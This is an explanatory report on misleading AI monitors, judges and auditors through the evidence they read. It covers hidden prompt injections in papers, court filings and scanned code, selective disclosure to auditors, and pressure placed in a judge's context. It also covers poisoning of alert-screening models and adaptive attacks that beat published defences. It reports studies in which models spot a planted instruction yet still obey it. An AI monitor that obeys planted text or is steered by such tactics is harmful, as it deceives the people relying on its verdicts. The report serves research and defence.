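# Manipulating AI monitors and auditors through what they observe

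## How a monitor can be misled without touching its code

An AI monitor is an automated system that examines evidence and reports whether something is acceptable. Conference organisers use monitors to help review papers, employers to screen job applications, security teams to scan code, and AI developers to watch other AI systems. Evidence means everything the monitor reads before it reports, such as documents, code, data samples, answers to queries, logs, sensor readings and the context around them. Many monitors now run on a large language model (LLM), which is an AI model that reads and writes text. In a formal check, the auditor examines a system that belongs to another party, the auditee.

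Shaping what a monitor reads is usually easier than breaking into its software. The person who wants a favourable report often wrote the evidence, supplies it, or owns the site where the sensor stands, and can therefore influence the monitor's report without changing its code.

### From evidence to report

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM evaluator as a function, R = P_θ(X, C). X is the set of samples to evaluate, C is the context (instructions, criteria, worked examples, earlier exchanges), θ is the model's parameters, and R is the result. The formula does not include who wrote X. Someone who changes X, or adds a sentence to C, can change R without altering θ.

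In practice, monitoring and auditing run in four steps, and outsiders have some influence over each. Their influence is usually greatest in the first step, collecting evidence. Auditors differ in how much they can access directly. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, note that a company's own teams typically see the training data and the inside of the model, while outside researchers can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Regulators and hired auditors mostly fall somewhere in between. An auditor has to ask the auditee for anything it cannot access, and the auditee decides what to hand over.

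Next, software converts the evidence into a form the model can read. It pulls the text out of a PDF, cuts long files into pieces, and throws away most of the layout. White text on a white page, which a human reader would probably miss, can end up looking like the rest of the text. The author of a very long file may also influence which parts of it the model reads.

The model then makes a judgment, which depends partly on wording, tone, and any surrounding information about who is asking and what will follow from the answer. Finally, more software turns the model's output into a score, label or alarm and passes it to a person or another program. Outsiders rarely control this last step, but they can learn from it. A rejected applicant can revise and resubmit, and a vendor can dispute a failed check and ask for another. If the report is a single number, the auditee knows which number to target.

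### Five routes

One way to mislead a monitor is to plant instructions for it in the evidence it reviews. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes tests on malicious scripts with "Notice to AI" comments written to make a scanner classify the code as benign.

Selection and dilution can mislead a monitor without any false statements. The manipulator either chooses which genuine items the monitor gets, or buries the bad ones under so much harmless material that they hardly count. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) considers a case of selection, in which a company that knows its model is unfair gives the auditor a subsample picked to improve the fairness score.

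A system can also behave differently during an inspection, or its owner can change its surroundings beforehand. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran cleaner in the emissions laboratory than on the road, as an example of a manipulated test.

Telling a monitor what a good or bad result would lead to can create pressure or incentives that change its verdict, even though the item under review stays the same. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told an AI judge that high scores would get the judged model deployed to millions of users, and the share of borderline-harmful answers the judge flagged fell from 33.1 to 23.3 percent.

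The remaining route is to corrupt the monitor's training data. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) trained models to screen security alerts. The training data labelled one user's malicious alerts as benign, and the models then dismissed every malicious alert from that user.

None of this is hacking in the usual sense. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, leave attacks on the platform that hosts a model to ordinary cybersecurity. An intruder who edits a verdict in a database has broken in, and access logs may show it, whereas someone who adds a sentence to a document and submits it has used the system as its designers intended. Corrupting the training data comes closest to hacking because it changes the model itself, but even that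 may not require a break-in. In the scenario that Karlsen and Eilertsen describe, the security team itself installs the corrupted model because it beat the old one on a benchmark.

Vassilev and colleagues also set aside inaccuracy that involves no adversary. If a monitor misses one violation in ten by accident, most violators cannot rely on that, because they cannot tell in advance which one it will miss. An attacker looks for a kind of violation that gets through and then submits only that kind. An error rate measured on ordinary items is therefore a poor guide to how often the monitor will miss items designed to pass.

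### Why language models follow planted instructions

Prompt injection is text that someone places in the evidence and that an LLM treats as an instruction. The name comes from SQL injection, an attack on websites in which a visitor types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never runs that text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that LLMs may never get an equally complete fix. The operator's instructions and the evidence reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each next token from everything before it. If a recruiter asks an LLM to score a CV that contains a hidden line ordering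 its approval, the request and the hidden line are both just earlier text in that sequence.

Developers wrap each part of the sequence in tags that show whether it came from the operator, the user, an outside document or the model's own reasoning, and they train the model to give some sources more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how well those tags separate the sources inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier (a probe) to tell from the model's internal activations which tag a passage carried. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

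Ye and colleagues then ran the probe on an ordinary conversation about gardening. With correct tags, the passages of model reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85 percent. The figure was 83 percent with every tag removed and 85 percent with the whole conversation tagged as user text, so style outweighed the label. These figures come from one conversation and one model, but they found the same pattern with other roles and other models. Role confusion also predicted behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the probe measured the least confusion to 70 percent where it measured the most. A passage in a document submitted to a monitor can therefore carry some of the operator's authority simply by sounding like the operator.

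Warnings and delimiters are useful engineering practices but do not create a hard security boundary, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that map instructions and data into the same vector space without enforcing a separation between them. The proof does not show how often attacks succeed, and it does not cover architectures that enforce the separation.

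### Evasion and poisoning

Researchers were studying manipulated inputs long before LLMs. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks that corrupt a model's verdicts mainly by when they happen. In evasion, the attacker alters an item when the model is in use so that the trained model misclassifies it, while in poisoning, the attacker alters what the model learns from. Spam filters were early targets of both. By 2004 researchers had shown that spammers could get past simple filters, for instance by adding innocent words to a message, and by 2008 others had poisoned a filter's training data.

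Planted instructions resemble evasion in that they arrive with the item at the time of use, but they work differently. An innocent word in a spam message pushes a score over a threshold, while an injected instruction replaces the task. Injection works because generative models "combine the data and instruction channels", as Vassilev and colleagues put it. Dilution is closer to the spammer's use of innocent words. Behaviour that changes under inspection fits neither term well, because each piece of evidence may be accurate for the moment when the inspector gathered it.

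Poisoning a model can take very little material. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 planted documents compromised models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The poisoned models produced gibberish when given a trigger phrase, which is a cruder effect than a wrong verdict on a chosen target.

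In the alert-screening experiment, Karlsen and Eilertsen used 1,000 made-up alerts, 850 of them benign, and added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, labeled "benign". Before any training, their two models classified 18.0 and 17.3 percent of the test alerts correctly. After training on the corrupted data, both scored 82.7 percent, but both also classified every malicious alert from Alice as benign. A team that looked only at the overall scores would think training had made the monitor much better.

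But a model that called everything benign would also score about 85 percent on alerts like these. The second model's scores before and after, 17.3 and 82.7, add up to exactly 100, as they would if it had gone from flagging everything to flagging nothing. The monitor may therefore have stopped catching anyone, although Karlsen and Eilertsen interpret the result as a blind spot for one user. The accuracy figure is consistent with both explanations.

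### Detection rate and false alarm rate

The detection rate and the false alarm rate are better measures. The detection rate is the share of real violations that a monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share it does not flag. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable items that the monitor flags.

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 items, of which 100 are violations. It catches 90 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,900 items. That gives 90 true alarms and 198 false ones. Now suppose manipulation cuts the detection rate to 60 percent and changes nothing else.

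| | Before manipulation | After manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 90 | 60 |
| Violations missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 198 | 198 |
| Total alarms | 288 | 258 |
| Items classified correctly | 97.9% | 97.6% |

Four times as many violations get through, but the operator sees only about a tenth fewer alarms. The number of false alarms varies by chance by about 14 from one batch to the next, so a single drop of 30 would not look very strange. Even a lasting drop could have a harmless cause, since a monitor working normally would also produce about 258 alarms if there were 66 violations instead of 100. The number of alarms depends on both how many violations there are and how well the monitor finds them. To separate the two, the operator needs items whose correct answers are already known.

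Manipulation can even make a monitor look better to someone who tracks only complaints about false alarms. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, a judge based on the model Qwen2.5-72B wrongly flagged 10.0 percent of clearly safe answers on one benchmark and flagged 38.7 percent of borderline-harmful ones. After the judge read that low scores would lead to retraining of the judged model, it flagged 7.3 percent of the safe answers and 32.7 percent of the borderline-harmful ones.

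### What an attacker knows and controls

Attackers differ in their capabilities and their knowledge. Of the capabilities that Vassilev and colleagues list, three matter most here: control over the items the model sees in use, control over some of its training data, and the ability to query it and see its answers. They also list control over the model and over its source code, but either would mean tampering with the monitor itself. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries show, and a grey-box attacker falls somewhere in between.

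Most outsiders start with close to black-box access, but this gives the monitor only limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also practice on a substitute. Researchers got past a commercial email filter by training their own model to imitate it, then using what they learned against the real filter. If the monitor runs on a commercial LLM, an attacker may be able to rent the same model. A software author who can test repeatedly against their own copy of a scanner is in a much stronger position than a job applicant who gets one attempt.

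A monitor should therefore be tested against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and changes tactics to suit it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to talk a model out of its rules). Most of the original papers had reported attack success near zero, but attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. For two defences that emphasise the trusted part of the input, success on the same benchmark rose from as low as 1 percent with a fixed set of attacks to above 95 percent with adapted ones.

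Real attackers often put in less effort than this. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed ample computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. Studies of actual evasion find cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial pages among them, whose makers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images. A result against an adaptive attacker is therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast of losses. It is still the figure to ask for, because a test against a fixed list of old attacks measures only how the monitor does on that list, and an attacker with something to gain can try other attacks.

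### Auditors that are not language models

Auditors can be statistical procedures or people who work with automated tools. A procedure that compares approval rates between two groups does not follow instructions in its data, so prompt injection does not work on it, but it can still be misled in other ways. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, the auditor estimates a fairness measure solely from what the audited company discloses. The auditor can calculate correctly and still be wrong about the company, because the company chose the records. A human inspector who relies on logs and sensor readings has much the same problem when the inspected party keeps the logs or controls the room where the sensor is.

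## Hidden instructions to AI peer reviewers

Journals and conferences ask other researchers in the field to judge a paper before publishing it. Submissions have grown faster than the supply of willing reviewers, and some reviewers now upload the PDF to a chatbot and submit the review it writes. An author who expects this can hide instructions to the chatbot in the paper, in text that a human reader will not see. Several teams have tried to measure how much such instructions change a review, and conference organisers have since used hidden instructions themselves to catch reviewers who use chatbots.

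### From the 2025 preprints to a retraction

The practice became widely known in mid-2025. Nikkei Asia reported hidden text addressed to AI reviewers in 17 preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) from 14 institutions, as Jones (2026) recounts in *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers*. The authors had used white or tiny type to ask for praise without criticism. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) note in *Publish to Perish* that leading conferences had accepted some of these papers. A commentary by Zhicheng Lin discussed 18 such manuscripts, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026). People found them by searching for words such a message would probably contain, so the count leaves out papers whose messages were worded differently or disguised.

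Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes another case, found by Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden who investigates suspect research. Brown was searching Google Scholar for hidden prompts out of curiosity and opened a paper on SSRN, another preprint server. Brown searched the PDF for a single word and found a tiny text box inside a figure, in exactly the same colour as the graph, then reported it on PubPeer, a site where readers comment on papers.

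The journal version of that paper has no such text box. The authors may have deleted it before submission or after review, or the journal's production staff may have redrawn the figure. Readers cannot tell which from the published article alone, and they would have had no reason to look. The most important file is the one the reviewers received, which journals rarely make public.

In October 2026 the Taylor & Francis journal *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* published a different paper, by five academics at Northeast Forestry University in China, with hidden instructions to AI reviewers still in it. Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University in Montreal, pointed it out on LinkedIn. By 19 November the publisher had retracted the paper for breaching its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher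 after investigation* (2026). Tomorrow's Publisher reports that the authors confirmed adding the instructions to a revised version of the manuscript, in white one-point type inside the data availability statement. Authors normally revise after a first round of reviews, so they had probably read their reviewers' comments before they added the instructions.

Arsel told Jones that the case pointed to wider problems, including reviewers who do not read the papers and publishers who leave steps such as final copyediting to machines. Lin cautioned that finding hidden instructions does not show how often they change the outcome of a review. Researchers have tested this in simulated reviews, with results ranging from no effect to the acceptance of every paper.

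### One model, three results

Three experiments from 2025 tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and got very different results. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Keuper told the models that ICLR accepts fewer than a quarter of papers and placed a short request for high scores before each paper's text. The share of papers that GPT-5-mini rated "borderline accept" or higher rose from 54 to 100 percent.

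Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, gave GPT-5-mini 1,441 papers to review from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large AI conference. A hidden request for a positive review raised the average rating only from 6.86 to 7.21 out of 10. Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, tried 15 kinds of manipulation on 13 models, and none of the 15 changed the share of papers that GPT-5-mini accepted.

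Part of the gap comes from what each team measured. ICLR reviewers can give a 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, and the acceptance threshold is between 5 and 6. In Zhu and colleagues' ICLR sample, before any injection, GPT-5-mini gave 3 percent of papers a 3 and 15 percent a 5. If an injected instruction raised all of those papers to a 6 and left the others unchanged, acceptance would rise from 82 to 100 percent, but the average score would rise by only 0.24. A rise of 0.35 in the average can therefore accompany a large change for papers near the threshold.

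The planted requests also differed. Keuper asked for high scores from the start, while Zhu and colleagues first made a general request, which never produced a 10. When they asked specifically for the top score, GPT-5-mini gave it to 30 percent of papers.

The reviewer's own instructions also have a large effect. Zhu and colleagues told the model to be critical and showed it a reference paper for each possible score, one that all its human reviewers had given that score. Half of the ICLR papers got an 8. Without the reference papers, about two-thirds did. When the researchers told the model to act as the harshest member of a top conference's committee, only 7 percent got an 8. That shift is much larger than the one the general hidden request produced, so two experiments with the same model and planted text could get different results if they gave the reviewer different instructions.

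Sahoo and colleagues made the model's task more demanding by having it score seven criteria separately, including novelty and ethics, and justify each score in writing. A paper needed at least 21 of 35 points to be accepted. Some manipulations raised GPT-5-mini's average total by up to 1.84 points but didn't change its acceptance rate. Cost also limited the test of commercial models to 50 papers, 15 of which were blank conference templates. The researchers included the templates because accepting one would be an obvious failure, but a model needs little judgment to reject a blank template.

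### Reviewers that accept nearly everything

A hidden instruction cannot raise a paper's rating much if the model already rates it highly. Collu and colleagues took two papers that ICLR had rejected and asked GPT-4o to review each five times. The average ratings were 8.3 and 8.0 out of 10. When the researchers added a message copied from one of the 2025 preprints, the averages were 8.7 and 8.0, and the model still listed weaknesses. They then tested all five messages that Lin had collected, with four differently worded requests for a review and ten repetitions of each, and found no measurable effect.

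This ceiling effect probably explains only part of the result. Collu and colleagues wrote their own instructions with more technical care, and these raised GPT-4o's scores significantly more than the instructions from the 2025 preprints did. The scores therefore had some room to rise above the baseline, and the preprints' messages were weak. The test covers one model and two papers, so it does not show that the preprints' messages would fail elsewhere.

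Keuper writes in the abstract that many models accept more than 95 percent of papers without any injection, but in the results only two of the ten do, at 98 and 99 percent, and two more reach 94. Human reviewers gave a positive rating in 43 percent of cases. With the favourable instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose only from 94 to 100 percent. When Keuper instead hid a line that called the paper bad and asked for low scores, the acceptance rates of Gemini 2.5 Pro and four other models fell to zero. These models had also been following the favourable instruction, but they already accepted so many papers that it could change very little.

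Three of the models Keuper tested, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, had acceptance rates between 5 and 17 percent whatever the hidden instructions were. This is weak evidence that they resist manipulation, because between 56 and 70 percent of their ratings were numbers that do not exist on the ICLR form, most often a 4. A reviewer in a hurry would probably not use a model that so often gives invalid ratings.

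Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, avoided the ceiling by starting from a urology manuscript that none of their three models would accept. They made one version without flaws and three with flaws planted in the methods, results or discussion, and ran each condition 30 times. Adding a hidden recommendation to the text raised acceptance from 0 to nearly 100 percent for all three models. The models also found every planted flaw less often, in 8.5 percent of reviews with the hidden text compared with 18.9 percent without it. The effect is clear for this manuscript, but repeated runs on one manuscript are weak evidence about others.

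Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, asked four models to accept or reject 180 medical manuscripts, then planted an instruction to do the opposite. The models reversed their decisions in 608 of 720 cases (84.4 percent). Because they had accepted most of the manuscripts at first, 643 of the 720 instructions called for rejection, the opposite of what a cheating author wants. Of the 77 that called for acceptance, 58 succeeded. That figure may be somewhat high, because the researchers did not rerun unchanged manuscripts, and models that accept most manuscripts might have accepted some of the 77 on a second try without the instruction.

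The newest of these experiments, Li, Xiong and colleagues' *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (May 2026), tested 12 models on 898 papers. It measured the effect of injection only on papers that a model had first rated below 8, counting how many rose to 8 or more. Simple instructions raised a substantial fraction of these papers to that level, and the effect differed sharply between model families. Selecting papers with low first scores can exaggerate the effect if scores vary from run to run, but Li and colleagues kept that variation small by setting the models' temperature to zero.

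| Study | Papers | Models | Measure | Result with hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keuper | 1,000 | 10 | Share rated borderline accept or better | GPT-5-mini from 54% to 100% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1,441 | GPT-5-mini, with some tests of GPT-4o-mini | Average rating out of 10 | GPT-5-mini from 6.86 to 7.21 |
| Collu and colleagues, messages from real preprints | 2 | GPT-4o | Average rating out of 10 | No measurable change |
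| Sahoo and colleagues | 200, or 50 for commercial models | 13 | Change in acceptance rate | From none to 86%, depending on the model |
| Choi and colleagues | 1, in four versions | 3 | Share accepted | From 0% to nearly 100% |
| Tomazini and colleagues | 180 | 4 | Reversed recommendations | 84.4%, mostly toward rejection |
| Li and colleagues | 898 | 12 | Papers rising from below 8 to 8 or more | A substantial fraction |

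### Newer models, warnings and file formats

The age of the model explains some of the spread. Zhu and colleagues also ran their targeted requests on the older GPT-4o-mini, which gave the top score to nearly 57 percent of papers, compared with 30 percent for GPT-5-mini. When the hidden text asked for a review with only one weakness, GPT-4o-mini complied in up to 81 percent of cases and GPT-5-mini in 30 percent. In Sahoo and colleagues' tests, the largest rise in acceptance was 86 percent for Mistral Small, an open model with 22 billion parameters, 13 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and zero for GPT-5. Among the open models, size was a poor predictor of resistance. Most of the manipulations worked on Gemma 3, which has 27 billion parameters, but failed on the slightly larger Qwen3.

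Choi and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt that encouraged criticism, but two of their three models still accepted every manipulated manuscript. The third, GPT-4o mini, accepted almost none, but it recommended no more than minor revisions for any of them and raised their scores.

Tomazini and colleagues told the models to ignore any recommendation inside the manuscript and to report it if they found one. The share of reversals fell only from 84.4 to 76.8 percent, and they conclude that warnings do not meaningfully help. But for instructions that asked for acceptance, which are the ones that matter for authors trying to get a paper published, reversals fell from 58 to 31 out of 77. That group is small, and Claude Opus 4 accounts for much of the drop.

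The same experiment shows that a model can point out a hidden instruction and follow it anyway. After the warning, DeepSeek-V3 pointed out the planted text in 61.1 percent of manuscripts but still reversed its recommendation in 99.4 percent. Claude Opus 4 pointed it out in 98.8 percent and reversed its recommendation in 38.9 percent. Without a warning, Claude refused to review 19 of the manuscripts on ethical grounds.

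Sometimes the hidden text never reaches the model. Keuper found that ChatGPT and two common PDF readers extracted white and tiny text, while software that reads an image of the page missed it. Gemini's website also missed it, apparently because it reads an image of the page too. Keuper had tested the instructions by inserting them directly into the models' input, so a reviewer who instead uploaded such a PDF to Gemini's website might have got a review that the instructions didn't affect. The file format seems to matter, since Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed 97.8 percent of its recommendations when Tomazini and colleagues uploaded Word files with white text.

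### How ICML caught its reviewers

The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) put hidden instructions into every submission themselves. They had offered reviewers two policies. Policy A banned LLMs, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand the paper and polish their wording. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said that either policy was fine. Everyone the organisers later penalised had therefore agreed not to use an LLM.

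The method builds on work by Rao, Kumar, Lakkaraju and Shah. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then added invisible text to the paper's PDF that instructed an LLM to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who submitted a review containing both phrases had very probably given the PDF to an LLM and copied the answer.

The random draw protects honest reviewers from false matches. A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains about 14 billion possible pairs. Suppose a reviewer who has never used an LLM happens to write six phrases from the dictionary. Six phrases make 15 pairs, so the chance that the organisers drew one of those pairs for this paper is 15 in 14 billion, or roughly one in a billion. If all of ICML's roughly 80,000 reviews were like this one, the chance of any false match would be about 0.00008. Agarwal and colleagues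 put the actual figure for all reviews under Policy A at 0.0001.

Unlike ordinary AI-text detectors, the calculation does not depend on a theory of how AI prose differs from human prose. Collu and colleagues mention one detector of AI-written reviews that wrongly flags more than 20 percent of human-written ones. ICML did not use such detectors, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was reporting it.

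The organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1 percent of the total, by 506 reviewers. Of those reviewers, 398 were reciprocal, meaning that a submission had named them to review other papers in return. ICML rejected the 497 papers attached to those 398 people, about 2 percent of all submissions. It deleted every flagged review and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews had contained the phrases. Some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, and other papers lost reviews and needed new reviewers.

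Agarwal and colleagues stress that a flag shows only that the reviewer used an LLM at some point, and is not evidence of the review's quality or the reviewer's intentions. The 0.0001 figure covers only false alarms. The detection rate is unknown and probably much lower than the organisers would like.

In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80 percent of the time. If offenders' models had complied 80 percent of the time and every offender had pasted the answer unchanged, 795 flags would correspond to about 990 offending reviews. But rewording the answer could easily remove one of the phrases. Reviewers could also learn about the method, which was public for almost the whole review period, and remove the hidden text or work around it. Agarwal and colleagues say that the method may catch only the most careless users.

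*Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* cites a far higher estimate of AI use from Latona and colleagues, who found that at least 15.8 percent of reviews at ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. The two figures are hard to compare, because the ICLR estimate covers lighter assistance and reviewers who had not promised to avoid AI. ICML's 1 percent is also a share of all reviews, including those under Policy B, which the organisers did not penalise, so the rate among Policy A reviewers must have been higher.

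ICML's test results suggest that leading models still read and obeyed hidden text in papers in early 2026. A model that adds ICML's two phrases to a review might still refuse an author's hidden instruction to inflate the score, because adding the phrases is a mild request that doesn't conflict with anything the reviewer asked for. If developers teach their models to ignore instructions in uploaded documents, they will protect reviews from dishonest authors but also disable ICML's watermark.

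### The self-defence argument

Some commentators have defended authors who hide instructions as merely protecting their papers from cheats, since the text can affect only a reviewer who gives the paper to an LLM, which most venues forbid. Collu and colleagues distinguish three aims an author might have: to make the LLM refuse to write a review, in the hope that the reviewer will then read the paper; to make it leave a trace that exposes the reviewer; and to get a favourable verdict. They regard only the last as close to malicious.

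The self-defence argument is hard to accept for the 2025 preprints because their hidden messages were requests for favourable verdicts. Such a request does not stop a reviewer from using an LLM or reveal that one was used. The author gains from the reviewer's misconduct, to the disadvantage of others competing for the same places. Some conferences have also begun to use AI reviews officially, and there the hidden text would mislead a reviewer that is breaking no rule.

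In a July 2025 statement quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (Willison, 2025), ICML's organisers said that using a hidden prompt to seek a favourable review was scientific misconduct, even though the conference did not allow its reviewers to use LLMs that year. They compared the practice to bribery, where an author who offers a reviewer money is guilty whether or not the rules let reviewers take it. They accepted hidden prompts that only detect LLM use, a method they used themselves a year later.

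Other bodies have written similar rules. According to Li and colleagues, ICLR's policy for 2026 classes hidden instructions to LLMs as research misconduct. In September 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed new guidelines in South Korea that ban hidden prompts and restrict the use of AI. Rules on reviewers' use of AI vary more. Tomazini and colleagues found that 78 of the 100 leading medical journals give guidance on AI in peer review. Of those 78, 59 percent prohibit it and 41 percent permit it if the manuscript stays confidential.

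### Objections to traps set by organisers

NeurIPS adopted a similar trap for its 2026 conference, where reviewers may use chatbots for background research but not upload the papers to them. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports public objections from several reviewers. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on. He would rather discuss how reviewers should use AI than forbid it.

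Reviewers who find the organisers' hidden text may wrongly blame the paper's authors, as Auer did. He sometimes converts PDFs to Word files when he reviews, and the conversion made some of the hidden text visible. He rejected the paper because he assumed that the authors had planted it. He withdrew the objection only after he found hidden text in a second paper and saw other reviewers discussing it on Reddit. A reviewer who knows that conferences treat such text as misconduct, but not that the organisers put it there, could easily do the same and never find out. The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that it asks reviewers who report the text not to penalise the paper, but this does not reach reviewers who never report it.

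Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing and in the conference's copy of her own paper. If the telltale phrases were also the same each time, honest reviewers might use one by chance, and NeurIPS would lack the random draw that protects them at ICML. The committee would not discuss the details, saying that doing so would make the method less effective. Atito mainly objects that the trap puts the blame on reviewers, who are the most visible part of a system with larger problems.

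Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, defends the method as workable and says researchers there gave it "overwhelming support". He says people were tired of colleagues who pasted in AI-generated reviews without making any effort of their own.

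## Hidden instructions in a court filing and in job applications

Litigants and job applicants have put hidden instructions to AI in their documents, as some researchers have in their papers. In August 2026 the Connecticut Superior Court sanctioned a plaintiff for doing so. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes the decision as apparently the first of its kind in the US. By then, researchers at the job site Indeed had found similar text in real résumés and tested how well such text works.

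### The Connecticut case

Matthew Elliott, who represented himself, sued the New York Bariatric Group in October 2025 over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. He later asked for a default, a ruling against a defendant who has not responded as the rules require, but the chief clerk refused. On 24 July 2026, Elliott filed a new motion for default with white text in 3-point type under the heading and again at the end. The text, reproduced in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026), instructed any AI model reviewing the document to make its output agree with the filing and work toward reversing the clerk's decision. Another filing repeated part of the text.

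These two filings had more white space than Elliott's others, which revealed the hidden text. White text does not show on paper, but it still takes up room. Bush and Gray write that the judge, Walter Spader, noticed the extra space while going through the case file on paper. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* says that someone who works for the court noticed it.

On 31 July the court ordered Elliott to explain why it should not sanction him and warned him about concealed text, according to Search Engine Journal. Elliott kept hiding text in his filings. One contained a hidden line of nonsense. On the morning of the hearing, 4 August, he submitted another with a hidden greeting in which he hoped the reader could not see it, and one with a hidden link to a SpongeBob video. He told the court that the original instructions were an audit to find out whether anyone was really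 reading his motions, because some orders had contained only the word "DENIED". He said the later messages were jokes.

Spader did not believe him, and the audit would not have worked very well. A person found the text, although Elliott told 404 Media that there were only two possible outcomes: the court used no AI and nobody would ever find it, or an AI would read it and so confirm that the court used one. An instruction to agree with the motion is also a poor test for AI, since a judge might grant the motion on its merits and a model might read the instruction and ignore it. To detect AI use, ICML's organisers asked for two odd phrases, which gave nobody an advantage.

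Connecticut had adopted a rule on generative AI only weeks before Spader's order of 6 August. The rule requires people who use AI to verify its output, mainly because of invented case citations, and does not mention text written to mislead somebody else's tool. In the order, which Berman (2026) quotes at length in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, Spader relied instead on the duty of candour and the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. He also found that the hidden text contradicted the certification of good faith that every filer makes. He compared the text to an ex parte communication, a message to the judge that the other side cannot see or answer.

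Spader took away Elliott's right to file electronically, so Elliott must now bring paper copies to the clerk's office. Spader did not fine him, and the lawsuit continues. *When the Filing Talks to the Machine* (Kumar and Kumar, 2026) quotes Spader as writing that a first offence might have earned a "no harm, no foul" response, but that repeating it after a warning called for a firmer one. Elliott may still use AI to prepare his filings if he checks the results.

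Elliott objected that the court scans paper filings, so faint text could still get through. He is partly right. Pale grey or very small type might survive printing, and scanning software might turn it back into text that a model can read. White text vanishes when printed, so a scan can't pick it up.

### Whether any AI read it

Spader wrote that no AI at the court read the hidden text, because the court does not use AI to review filings. He had decided the motion from a printed copy. It is unknown whether the defendant's lawyers put the motion through an AI tool. Spader held that the attempt was wrong either way, because Elliott had aimed the text at any tool a reader might use.

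404 Media later gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide the case, and ChatGPT ruled against the motion. When the reporters asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed one and ignored it. This was a single trial with no injection-free copy for comparison, and a model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence. ChatGPT apparently mentioned the injection only when asked, which might worry a lawyer more.

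Spader cited a Brazilian case from earlier in 2026 in which an AI did read the hidden text. Two lawyers had put white text in a petition to a labour court. According to the law firm Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026), the text instructed the court's AI not to challenge the petition, whatever its other instructions. Kumar and Kumar report that the court's system caught and blocked the text. The court fined the lawyers, and the matter went to attorney disciplinary authorities.

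Both of these attempts failed, and only failed attempts are likely to become public. If hidden text has ever changed a summary that a judge or lawyer relied on, probably only the person who wrote the text would suspect it.

### The page and the text layer

A PDF viewer draws the page using the font, size, colour and position of each piece of text, while extraction software usually keeps only the characters (the text layer). A model given the extracted text can therefore read words that a person viewing the page can't see.

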